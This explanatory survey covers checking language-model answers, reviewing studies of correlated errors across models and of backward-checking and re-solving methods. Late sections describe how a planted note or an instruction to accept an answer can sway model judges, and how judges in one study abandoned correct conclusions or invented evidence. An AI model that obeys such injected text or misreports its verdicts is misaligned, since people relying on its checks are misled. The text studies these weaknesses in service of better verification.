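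Knight and Leveson anticipated several objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, but the one with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program with several faults that others shared. All the common faults found in the preliminary analysis involved both universities, which suggests that they didn't come from bad habits learned at one of them. Each test case represented an unusual event on the radar, and if such an event happened every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years. The programs were small, though, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications.

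Supporters of N-version programming nevertheless criticised the paper, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Part of the disagreement may have been over a stronger claim than the one they made. In the 1986 paper, they rejected the assumption that the versions fail independently, but they explicitly did not conclude that N-version programming never works. They warned that it may be less reliable than independence predicts, and suggested that more versions might make up the difference.

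In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues reported clear evidence that diverse versions of a program bring some improvement over a single version, but no agreement on how much. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and systems engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Losing that check is serious because separate teams that follow the same wrong specification will all build the wrong thing.

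Littlewood and colleagues also describe a follow-up in which Ammann and Knight used the same programs. When a program failed on an input, they ran it again on a slightly altered input. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Changing a question slightly can therefore eliminate repeat failures from one fault but do almost nothing about another.

### Shared errors between language models

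Writing several versions of a program was expensive, so mostly safety-critical industries used the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Researchers can also compare the errors of many models on thousands of questions, which was impossible with 27 students.

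Difficulty is uneven for language models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. If each model failed independently half the time, all 37 would fail together about once in 137 billion questions. Some of the 160 may have wrong answer keys, so the models could have been right on those. But 160 is so far above what independence predicts that the variance in *t* must be large.

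The same work also looked at whether the models chose the same wrong option. If they had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. On some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on others their answers were not much more concentrated than random guesses.

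*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured *c*, the share of matching wrong answers, for pairs of models on two public leaderboards built on the question set MMLU. One had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both fail | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
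| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have by choosing at random. We would expect some of this, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. But for a verifier, it doesn't matter why the models chose the same wrong option. If *c* were 0.6 in the earlier example, about 10% of the answers on which two solvers agreed would be wrong, which is still better than the worst case.

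Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. On Helm, their regression implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both fail, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points on Helm but nearly 7 on HuggingFace, where a shared architecture adds nearly 8. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the effect of accuracy, since good models would agree on the right option and both be marked wrong.

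The errors that strong models make are harder to catch by comparing answers. Agreement between strong models isn't necessarily worth less overall, though, because they make fewer errors than weaker ones.

Models from different companies may also make the same errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

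Kim and colleagues then used one model, the judge, to supply the answer key for the others, which amounts to independent re-solving. Each judge tended to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared errors as correct, and to underestimate stronger models, because it rejected their right answers to questions it got wrong. The overestimates were sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own company.

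The problem persists in recent work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on the same legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, though nobody could have known which model was best before the answers were marked.

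Lu and colleagues looked for a similar effect when the verifier sees the candidate answer. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, comparing models' checks of their own solutions with their checks of solutions from the same model family and from other families. Checking across families generally gave the largest verifier gain, and self-checking the smallest. Models that solved problems more accurately were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

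Lu and colleagues measured similarity between the solutions of 12 models by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its text and comparing the lists. This gave 24 pairings within model families and 108 across them. In both groups, more similar pairs had higher false acceptance rates. Across families, the verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity rose. These are correlations, and similar text can reflect a shared style as well as shared reasoning. However, they found the same trend with another measure, based on the probability one model assigned to the other's solutions.

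Similarity may not be the only reason self-checking helps so little. Strong reasoning models often check their work while solving, so a separate check by the same model has fewer easily caught mistakes left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

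### Panels that agree on a falsehood

People often use several models and send only the cases where they disagree to a person or a more expensive check. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied the errors this misses. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, and made some false by changing a number or a name. Three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families then judged each claim true or false without access to any source. Because there are only two verdicts, the judges always agree when they are all wrong.

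Each type of change had 300 true claims and 300 false ones. The judges tended to miss the same falsehoods, with an average correlation between their errors of 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. To exclude claims that might be too obscure for any model, Zhou and Lin counted unanimous mistakes only on false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had detected. All three judges accepted 15.9% of those with changed numbers, 3.13 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They all accepted 3.1% of those with changed names, 18.13 times the expected rate.

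The larger multiple is the less alarming result. It represents about nine claims out of 286, and is so large because independent errors would almost never have produced a unanimous mistake. The 15.9% represents about 34 claims out of 214. Even among the claims that GPT-4o detected, some are harder than others for the smaller judges, so uneven difficulty could still account for much of the excess.

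Using larger models as judges didn't solve the problem. Of 190 false scientific claims, the panel of small models unanimously accepted 10, while a panel of larger models from the same three families, each with 27 to 72 billion parameters, accepted 21.

When Zhou and Lin gave the small panel a trusted source for each claim, unanimous false acceptance fell to zero on the changed numbers, the changed names and the scientific claims. On new claims with changed numbers, a majority of the judges accepted 42.7% of falsehoods when they had no sources. Consulting sources only when the judges disagreed still left 20.1% accepted, because unanimous mistakes went unchecked. Consulting them whenever a majority accepted a claim reduced the rate to zero.

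That result depends on having the right source. When a simple keyword search supplied up to three sentences for each scientific claim, the majority of judges accepted only 2.1% of false claims, down from 21.1%, but the share of true claims they accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%.

Sources could even make the judges worse at noticing that a claim contradicted itself. A majority of the judges accepted 1.3% of the claims falsified this way without a source, but 13.8% with one. Zhou and Lin suggest that a source helps with errors the judge can resolve by comparing the claim with the source, but not necessarily with errors in the claim's internal logic.

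## Experiments with backward checks on mathematics problems

Most experiments on working backward use mathematics problems, because these have a definite right answer and usually contain a number that can be hidden for the check. The earliest experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are now obsolete, so their designs are more relevant today than their scores. The main difficulty they ran into is also still relevant, since a plain majority vote among several solutions is hard to beat.

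### Counting how often the hidden number comes back

Weng and colleagues' method, Self-Verification, uses the backward check to choose among several answers. The model first solves the question five times, with some randomness so that the solutions can differ. For each candidate answer, a program then hides the numbers in the question one at a time, and the model makes ten attempts to recover each number. An answer's score is the number of successful recoveries, and the method selects the answer with the highest score. With only one attempt per number, several answers would often tie.

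The main results come from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model got 60.8% right when it wrote a single solution without a check. Choosing among five answers by working backward raised this to 65.1%. On five other sets of arithmetic problems, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points.

But the unchecked model had only one attempt at each question. Self-consistency is a fairer comparison because it also samples many solutions, then chooses the most frequent answer by vote. With the same model it reached 78.0%, a gain of 17 points compared with four for the backward check, although the vote may have drawn on more than five solutions. Weng and colleagues then used the backward check to choose between the two most frequent answers from the vote. Accuracy rose to 78.3%, which is about four more right answers on a test of 1,319 questions.

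Another comparison used only questions where the five solutions included the right answer and at least one wrong one, since a verifier can make a difference only on those. GSM8K had 601 such questions, with an average of 2.8 different answers each, so a random choice would be right about 36% of the time. The backward check chose correctly 58.9% of the time, 5.5 points more than the model's single most likely solution, which was right on 53.4% of the same questions. The check did much better on some sets of short problems. On MultiArith, it chose correctly 89.0% of the time, against 71.2% for the single solution, though only 73 questions qualified. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it gained less than one point.

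Backward checking barely helped weak models. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.84% to 13.92% with code-davinci-001, an earlier OpenAI model, and the check lowered accuracy with some smaller models. The same model solves each problem and checks the answer, and a model that can't do the arithmetic forward probably can't do it backward either.

### Adding up votes in both directions

Self-Verification ignores how many forward solutions led to each answer. Jiang and colleagues proposed a method called FOBAR that counts both kinds of evidence. Suppose the model writes $M_F$ forward solutions. The forward score of a candidate answer *a* is its share of the votes:

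$$P_F(a) = \frac{\text{number of forward solutions that end in } a}{M_F}$$

Now let $Z(a)$ be the number of times the model recovers a hidden number exactly when it starts from *a*, added up over every hidden number and every attempt. If *A* is the set of different candidate answers, the backward score is

$$P_B(a) = \frac{Z(a) + \epsilon}{\sum_{a' \in A} Z(a') + \epsilon\,|A|}$$

The constant ε is tiny (10⁻⁸) and only prevents division by zero when no candidate leads back to any hidden number. The combined score is

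$$P(a) \propto P_F(a)^{\alpha}\, P_B(a)^{1-\alpha}$$

Setting α = 1 gives self-consistency, and α = 0 gives a purely backward check. Jiang and colleagues used α = 0.5, which takes the geometric mean of the forward and backward scores, so a candidate needs some support from both.

The paper's example is a question about finding the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Of 40 forward solutions, 16 gave the right answer, 21, and 24 gave 23, so a majority vote would return 23. Those 24 probably stopped one step early, since 23 is the middle number, 69 ÷ 3. In the backward check, all ten attempts from 21 recovered the hidden 69, while all ten from 23 arrived at 75. The combined score before scaling is therefore √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63 for 21 and about 0.00002 for 23.

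In practice, backward votes are often less clear-cut. Elsewhere in the paper, the same question has 80% of the backward votes for 21 and 20% for 23. The scores are then √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.57 and √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35, or 62% and 38% after scaling, so 21 still wins. Forward votes can also correct backward votes. In the question about Joan's dimes, the backward votes favoured the wrong answer, 190, but 70% of the forward votes went to 1.9, which put it ahead by 57% to 43%.

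Jiang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on six sets of problems. These are the average accuracies with the better of their two prompts:

| Model | One solution | Forward vote | Self-Verification | Backward votes only | Both (FOBAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 78.7% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.6% | 86.0% | 83.1% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90.8% | 91.6% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

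Using both directions worked best for every model, but the advantage over a forward vote shrank from 1.8 points on the weakest model to 0.3 on the strongest. Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

Self-Verification did worse than the forward vote here, although Weng and colleagues had found that it helped slightly. One possible reason is the rewriting step, which garbled the question about the class of 50 students. FOBAR skips that step, and its backward votes alone scored about three points higher than Self-Verification on the two weaker models.

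The extra accuracy is expensive. If a question contains *N* numbers and the forward solutions produce |*A*| different answers, FOBAR needs

$$M_F + |A| \times N \times M_B$$

model calls, where $M_B$ is the number of attempts at each hidden number. GSM8K questions contain 3.8 numbers on average. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Jiang and colleagues used 10 forward solutions and 8 attempts per hidden number, so a question with two candidate answers takes about 71 calls and one with three takes about 101. The forward vote took 10. They found, though, that the accuracy of the vote levelled off as the number of solutions grew, so spending the extra calls on more forward solutions would probably not have closed the gap.

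By their count, the forward vote with GPT-3.5-Turbo got 505 questions wrong across the six sets. On 211 of these, none of the ten solutions had reached the right answer, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. On the other 294, at least one solution was right but lost the vote, so a better verifier could have corrected them. FOBAR reduced these 294 failures to 240. This is a net figure, since failures on SingleEQ rose from 28 to 29, so the backward votes must have overturned at least one right answer.

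### How well models work backward

Ranking candidates hides a weakness, because the right answer can come first even if the model seldom recovers the hidden number from it. Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often the model recovers that number. In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, after 20 miles and 15 miles before the end, so he travels 25 miles between stops. They hid the 20, gave the model the correct answer of 25, and asked for the missing number.

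With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 recovered the hidden number on 33.8% of GSM8K questions. Jiang and colleagues recorded 77.2% accuracy in the forward direction for the same family of models, with a different prompt. At the 33.8% rate, a verifier that made one attempt and accepted an answer only if it recovered the hidden number would reject about two thirds of correct answers.

Some of these failures are probably not failures of reasoning. On AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, the model recovered only 20.3% of hidden numbers, which seems too low to reflect GPT-3.5's ability to subtract. Ranaldi and Pucci marked replies by matching strings, which may have penalised some correct ones, and the model may have misunderstood what they wanted. Prompts that had it paraphrase the problem and then refine its reply raised the figure to 39.3% on AddSub and 66.2%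 on GSM8K, though a backward check would still reject about a third of right answers on GSM8K.

Ranaldi and Pucci also hid the entire question and had models reconstruct it from a written solution. Models did well, judging by the similarity of their reconstructions to the originals. But as Ranaldi and Pucci acknowledge, a step-by-step solution usually repeats much of the question, so a good reconstruction may need little reasoning.

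*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes backward reasoning among nine tests of each problem. In the backward test, the model has to work out a hidden number from the original solution. Other tests change the wording, change the numbers, or remove a condition so that the problem can't be solved. A problem counts as mastered only if the model passes all nine. GPT-4 solved 95.4% of GSM8K problems in their usual form but mastered 67.1%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it solved 75.8% and mastered about 39%. Requiring a pass on all nine tests would lower anyone's score, and most of the tests don't involve working backward, so the drop is only weak evidence about backward checks. It does suggest that a right answer is a poor guide to whether the model can handle the same problem from another direction.

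### Rebuilding the question from the solution

*RCOT* (2023) describes a method that uses the whole solution, not just the final answer. The model reads the solution and reconstructs the problem it appears to solve, then compares this in detail with the original problem to find invented conditions, overlooked conditions and misreadings of the question. The model then uses any differences as feedback to revise its solution.

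Suppose a model works out that Maria's 4 boxes contain 48 pencils and stops there. In the reconstructed problem, Maria would buy the pencils and give none away, so comparing it with the original should reveal the missing condition. This is more useful feedback than a mismatched number. But if the model wrote that 4 × 12 = 46 and then subtracted 9, the reconstructed problem could be identical to the original, and the comparison would miss the mistake.

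Jiang and colleagues suspected that such a complicated comparison would itself be unreliable, and they compared published results with their own. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, *RCOT* reports 84.6% on GSM8K. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, a single solution scored 80.7% and a forward vote 86.4%. On AQuA, *RCOT* reports 53.3%, lower than both the single solution (59.1%) and the vote (63.0%). The set-ups may differ, but reconstruction doesn't appear to have an advantage over voting.

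### Writing a program to check the answer

Song, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ProgCo*, had the model write its backward check as a short program. One of their questions asks for the original price of a book that cost $19.50 after a 25% discount. The program takes a proposed price, deducts 25%, and tests whether the result is 19.50. The right answer, $26, passes. A model that mistakenly added 25% to the sale price would answer about $24.38, which fails because deducting 25% from it gives $18.28.

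This version puts the answer into the question's conditions and calculates forward to a number that the question supplies, so the model doesn't have to recover a hidden number, which models have difficulty doing. Writing out the calculation also makes it harder for the model to agree with the answer without checking it.

The model writes the program before it sees any answer, which should stop a wrong solution from shaping the test. It then executes the program itself, line by line, so the program can include loosely defined functions that no real computer could run, such as one that tests whether a reply is structured as a letter. If the answer fails, the model reconsiders its solution and may keep or change it. If it changes the answer, it compares the two solutions, notes what differs, and solves the question again with those notes. It also revises the program, in case the error was there.

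The test is not fully independent of the solution it checks. The prompt for running the program includes the solution's working as well as its answer, along with an instruction to correct the program if the model finds a problem. A persuasive wrong solution could therefore influence the verdict.

After up to three rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.8% on GSM8K and from 36.2% to 44.2% on 500 problems from MATH. GPT-4o's rose from 95.1% to 95.8% on GSM8K and from 77.2% to 80.0% on the MATH problems. Simply prompting GPT-3.5 to reflect on its answers lowered its accuracy on GSM8K to 71.8%.

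Rejecting a correct answer does less harm in this design because the model can still keep that answer. Among the GSM8K answers that failed the check, the model corrected about 48% of the wrong ones and replaced about 15% of the right ones with wrong answers. When Song and colleagues removed the stage that compares the old and new solutions, the share of right answers that the model replaced with wrong ones rose to 35%.

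Voting did about as well here too. With GPT-3.5, a vote among ten solutions scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH, while the program method with up to five rounds scored 84.5% and 44.4%. Most answers pass early, so the average GSM8K question needed only 1.13 rounds of revision. But each round takes several model calls, and counting the steps in the published procedure gives roughly 11 calls per GSM8K question, about as many as ten votes need. The program method's clearest advantage was on tasks where voting can't be used, such as following detailed writing instructions. On that task, it raised GPT-3.5's share of fully correct replies from 58.2% to 63.0%.

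### Both directions on the same answer

*BiVerify* describes the most elaborate of these systems, which checks the answer by working backward, checks the reasoning by working forward, and tries to repair whatever fails.

For the backward check, a language model reads the question and the candidate answer and plans how to test the answer. Depending on the question, the plan might be to substitute the answer into an equation, check that it lies in the permitted range, or test whether it is a maximum. Another call to the same model carries out the plan. Both calls can use software for exact calculation, including SymPy for algebra and Z3 for testing whether a set of constraints can all hold, but the language model always decides whether the answer passes.

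The forward check is a form of step check. The model extracts the key claims $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ from the solution in order, and tests whether each follows from the question *q* and the claims before it:

$$q \wedge c_1 \wedge \dots \wedge c_{i-1} \models c_i$$

The symbol ⊨ means that $c_i$ is true in every case where everything to its left is true. This is the ideal, but in practice a language model judges whether it holds. The list also includes claims about completeness, such as that the solution includes every root or gives the largest possible value. The check stops at the first claim that fails, because later ones may depend on it.

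A scheduler chooses each step, always starting with the backward check. After a pass, it switches direction. After a failure, it tries to revise the solution. If it adopts a revision, it discards any earlier passes and repeats the check that failed. If it keeps the solution, it revises the plan for the check instead, on the assumption that the plan was at fault, and tries the check again. It accepts a solution only when that same version has passed in both directions.

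The question about the largest two-digit multiple of 7 shows why this rule matters. Suppose the candidate is 91, which passes a backward check that ignores the word "largest". The forward check then tests whether any larger multiple qualifies, finds that 98 does, and rejects 91. The model changes its answer to 98, which passes the forward check. The earlier backward check applied only to 91, so the scheduler runs a new one on 98 before accepting it. This is the fourth check, the most the system allows. If the system reaches its limit before accepting a candidate, it returns the latest one without accepting it.

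The experiments used 170 difficult competition problems and seven set-ups of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, some with extended reasoning ("thinking") switched on. Each set-up attempted every problem, giving 1,190 initial solutions, of which 543 were right and 647 were wrong.

| Method | Final accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial solution | 45.6% | – | – |
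| Backward check only | 54.4% | 119 | 15 |
| Forward check only | 61.4% | 210 | 22 |
| Both | 65.7% | 261 | 22 |

The combination repaired 51 more answers than the forward check alone, without spoiling any more. It also did far better than the program method, which repaired 79 answers and spoiled 23 in the version that runs real Python code. The best of the other published methods averaged 52.2%.

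These figures combine checking with repair. A system can catch a mistake and fail to correct it, or replace a right answer after a false rejection and later restore it. The paths that the scheduler took allow a rough estimate of how accurate the checks were on their own. In 421 cases, the initial solution passed both checks at the first attempt. About 81% of these solutions were right, which is roughly 341 right and 80 wrong. So the two checks together initially accepted about 12% of the wrong solutions and rejected about 37% of the right ones. The second figure comes from the other 202 right solutions, which must have failed at least one check. Only 22 of those 202 cases ended with a wrong answer, so the system usually kept or restored the right answer.

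On that estimate, immediate acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right from 45.6% to 81%. This probably overstates what the checks contribute, because the figures pool all seven set-ups, and many of the accepted answers may have come from one that started at 88.8% accuracy. Failing the checks was also informative. Only 30.1% of final answers were right in the cases that used all four backward checks, where no candidate can have passed in both directions.

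### What the gains depend on

The results for individual models are much less even than the average suggests:

| Set-up | Initial solution | Backward only | Forward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 88.8% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.8% | 57.1% | 69.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9% | 29.4% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
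| GPT-5.4-mini, thinking | 50.6% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking | 37.6% | 42.4% | 39.4% | 45.9% |

The checks did not improve the strongest set-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking. It had already solved every problem in four of the five sets, so there were only 19 wrong answers to fix, all in the hardest set. On that set, the combined system fixed one more answer than it spoiled, but it lost one right answer elsewhere. The forward check alone spoiled more answers than it fixed. When nearly all answers are right, wrongly rejecting even a small share of them can spoil more answers than the checks fix.

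The same model without thinking improved from 44.1% to 71.2% with both checks. Switching thinking on, with no separate check, gave 88.8%. The comparison doesn't account for how much computation each method used, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from giving a model that had answered too quickly more opportunity to work on the problem. The results for GPT-5.4-mini are consistent with this. Without thinking, it ended at 70.6%, slightly higher than the thinking version, and the forward check alone was enough to reach that score.

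*BiVerify* gives the iterative methods the same limit on rounds, but not the same number of model calls within a round. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash without thinking, the combined system averaged 27.8 calls and 534,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per problem, after the initial solution. The program method with Python used fewer calls but twice as many tokens, so the combined system didn't beat it by using more tokens. But the only voting method in the comparison chose among just three solutions, and it averaged 43.6%, below the initial score. A vote among 28 solutions would have been harder to beat, especially since voting did well in the earlier experiments.

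It is also hard to say how much the second direction added, because there was only one run of each kind. The backward checks in the combined runs produced a net gain of 199 right answers, but the backward-only runs gained only 104. Both kinds of run began with the same check on the same solutions, and the scheduler can rarely return to the backward check after going forward, so the backward-only runs must have differed in some other way.

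### Inside one model's check

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when it recognises a right answer, which the experiments above do not show. They trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on a single type of puzzle. The model receives a few numbers, such as 20, 14 and 40, and has to combine them by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 28. It tries one combination after another and labels each attempt, writing "not 28" after 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and "this works" after 40 × 14 ÷ 20 = 28.

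Lee and colleagues focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier parts of the text to the current word. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model reached the right answer. Switching off these heads stopped the model from recognising that it had succeeded. Switching off as few as three had the same effect, if they were the right three.

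The three heads are only part of the mechanism. Other ways of choosing heads produced different small groups that also disabled the check when turned off, and Lee and colleagues describe their finding as one critical component of a possibly larger circuit. The puzzle is unusually easy to check, because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to notice that two numbers match. A backward check ends with a similar comparison, but FOBAR leaves it to an ordinary program. The harder part is deciding which calculation to reverse, and the puzzle hardly tests that. Lee and colleagues also found similar components in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, so the mechanism isn't unique to the model trained on the puzzle.

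A simple classifier that read the model's internal state could tell right attempts from wrong ones, usually with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers could also make the model say it had found a solution when it had not, by adding the pattern for right attempts to that state.

### Mistakes that nobody chose

Those interventions inside the puzzle-trained model are the only deliberate interference with a verdict in these experiments. In the accuracy tests, the wrong answers came from the models' own attempts, so the error rates are averages over the mistakes models happen to make. Someone trying to get a wrong answer accepted could succeed more often than these rates suggest. About 80 wrong solutions passed both checks in *BiVerify*, although nobody had designed them to. An attacker could search for more like these, such as an answer that satisfies every condition except the one the check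 leaves out.

The design of the check also affects how an attacker could influence it. FOBAR's backward question contains the original question and the candidate answer but none of the working, so misleading text in a solution can affect the check only through the answer. The program method and the combined system both show the working to the model that gives the backward verdict. This may help the model interpret an unusual answer, but it also lets an attacker insert a false justification or an instruction to accept the answer.

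## Experiments with solving the problem again

A verifier that solves the problem again independently is given only the original question, so a false justification or hidden instruction in the first solution can't affect its answer. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Numerical answers are easy to compare, but when the answers are sentences, a model usually has to judge whether they mean the same thing, and it can get that wrong too.

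The system also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose one solver gets 57 for the number of pencils Maria has left and another gets 39. The system could withhold an answer, run a third solver, refer the question to a person, or have a model read both solutions and choose. It could also always keep the later answer, but then the earlier solution has no effect, and the system is only as accurate as the later solver.

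The new solver can be a fresh run of the same model, a different model, or the same model using a different method. A fresh run is the simplest to arrange, but it needs some randomness. Without it, the model will generally repeat its solution, and the agreement will not be evidence that the solution is correct. A different model has had different training and so may make different mistakes, although Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many wrong answers. A different method can help when the approach itself is wrong, rather than a step in carrying it out.

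*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) includes a case where the verifier repeated the solution's method. The problem asks for every remainder that *n*!/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), rounded down, can leave when divided by 32, where *n* is any positive whole number. The verifier tried the same limited range of *n* as the solution, found the same 11 remainders, and accepted the answer. But the list was missing five remainders, including 28, which occurs at *n* = 51. Once *n* is fairly large, the remainder is zero unless *n* + 1 or *n* + 2 is prime. There are infinitely many primes, so trying values one by one can't show that the list is complete. A solver that reasoned about primes would have had a better chance of noticing that remainders were missing.

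### The pull of the first answer

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early test of whether a judge does better when it works out its own answer. They had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions from two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, making 20 judgements, and a judgement counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

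| What GPT-4 did | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Judged the answers directly | 14 |
| Solved the problem first, with the answers in the prompt | 6 |
| Solved the problem separately, then judged with its own solution as a reference | 3 |

GPT-4 could easily solve some of these questions. In one example, it solved an elementary problem when asked separately, but misjudged the answers it was shown. Solving the problem first helped, but in many cases GPT-4 then made exactly the same mistake as those answers. This is anchoring, in which seeing an answer biases a solver toward it.

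The experiment is better evidence for solving before judging than for hiding the answers while GPT-4 solves the problem. Hiding them prevented only three more failures, which could easily be chance because the 20 judgements came from ten questions. Even in the last condition, GPT-4 saw the answers when it gave its verdict, so the comparison was not fully blind.

Other researchers soon applied the same separation to units smaller than a whole solution. Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023) checks factual claims. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model plans fact-checking questions about its first response, answers them in separate contexts, and then revises the response. For example, if a draft biography gives the wrong birthplace, the model would answer a question about where the person was born without seeing the draft.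 SelfCheck (Miao and colleagues, 2023) regenerates single steps of a solution.

Seeing a verdict can sway a judge, just as seeing an answer can, even when the judge gathers its own evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving records from one database to another. The judges could query the database, run code and inspect files. Each judge assessed a task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a sentence in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

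The false note turned up to 40% of the verdicts that were right without it into wrong ones, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent anyway. In 67–75% of the harmful changes with the two judges from Anthropic's Claude family, the judge likewise investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. The smaller judges also invented evidence or stopped looking as soon as they found something that fitted the note.

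Taking more turns to investigate didn't reliably keep the judges from changing correct verdicts. With more turns, the Claude judges changed them more often and the other two judges less often. The correlations were weak (between −0.27 and +0.23), and difficult cases might both need more investigation and make a judge easier to sway.

The wording of the note mattered more. In a separate test with one of the Claude judges, a note stating that a fault was present had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. Attributing the claim to an earlier model judge had less effect than attributing it to an expert, but the effect was still substantial. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes but did not eliminate them, and they also prevented some notes from correcting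 mistakes.

These judges inspected finished work rather than solving the problem again, but the result is relevant to setting up a second solver. The prompt should leave out reviewers' comments and earlier verdicts as well as the first answer. The system should also record the second answer before the solver sees any others, since these judges often reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

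### When the same mistake comes back

Jin and colleagues tested blind re-solving, and it did badly. They used six small models that take images and text, and five sets of questions about medical images. In the plain check, a model saw the image, the question and its own earlier answer in a fresh context, and judged whether the answer was right. In the blind version, the model answered the question again without seeing its earlier answer, and the two answers were compared. When the earlier answer was wrong, the new one was the same or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

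The table averages error rates across the models and question sets. The false rejection rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain check | 72.9% | 16.0% |
| Blind re-solving | 89.6% | 5.2% |
| Describing the image before seeing the answer | 58.9% | 25.5% |
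| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38.0% |

Blind re-solving accepted more wrong answers than the plain check on all five sets of questions. It also rejected fewer right ones, because the models mostly repeated their answers, right or wrong. An acceptance was therefore very weak evidence that an answer was right. Blind re-solving accepted right answers only about 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 11 points for the plain check.

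Jin and colleagues point out that image questions, unlike equations, aren't always easier to check than to solve. To check whether a scan shows a particular abnormality, the model has to recognise it, which was the original problem. If the model misread the scan the first time, it is likely to misread it again.

Using a different model may help. In another experiment, each of the six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. The experiment only tested judging, so it doesn't show how often a different model would repeat the error when solving the problem from scratch.

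Jin and colleagues got more from re-solving by using disagreements between answers to decide what to look at next. Their method, MirageCheck, starts with an answer that the plain check has accepted and has the model answer the question again blind. If the answers differ, the model turns the difference into a narrow question about the image. For example, if one answer places an abnormality on the left and the other on the right, the model is asked in a fresh run, without either answer, which side it is on. The system keeps the original answer only if this observation supports it.

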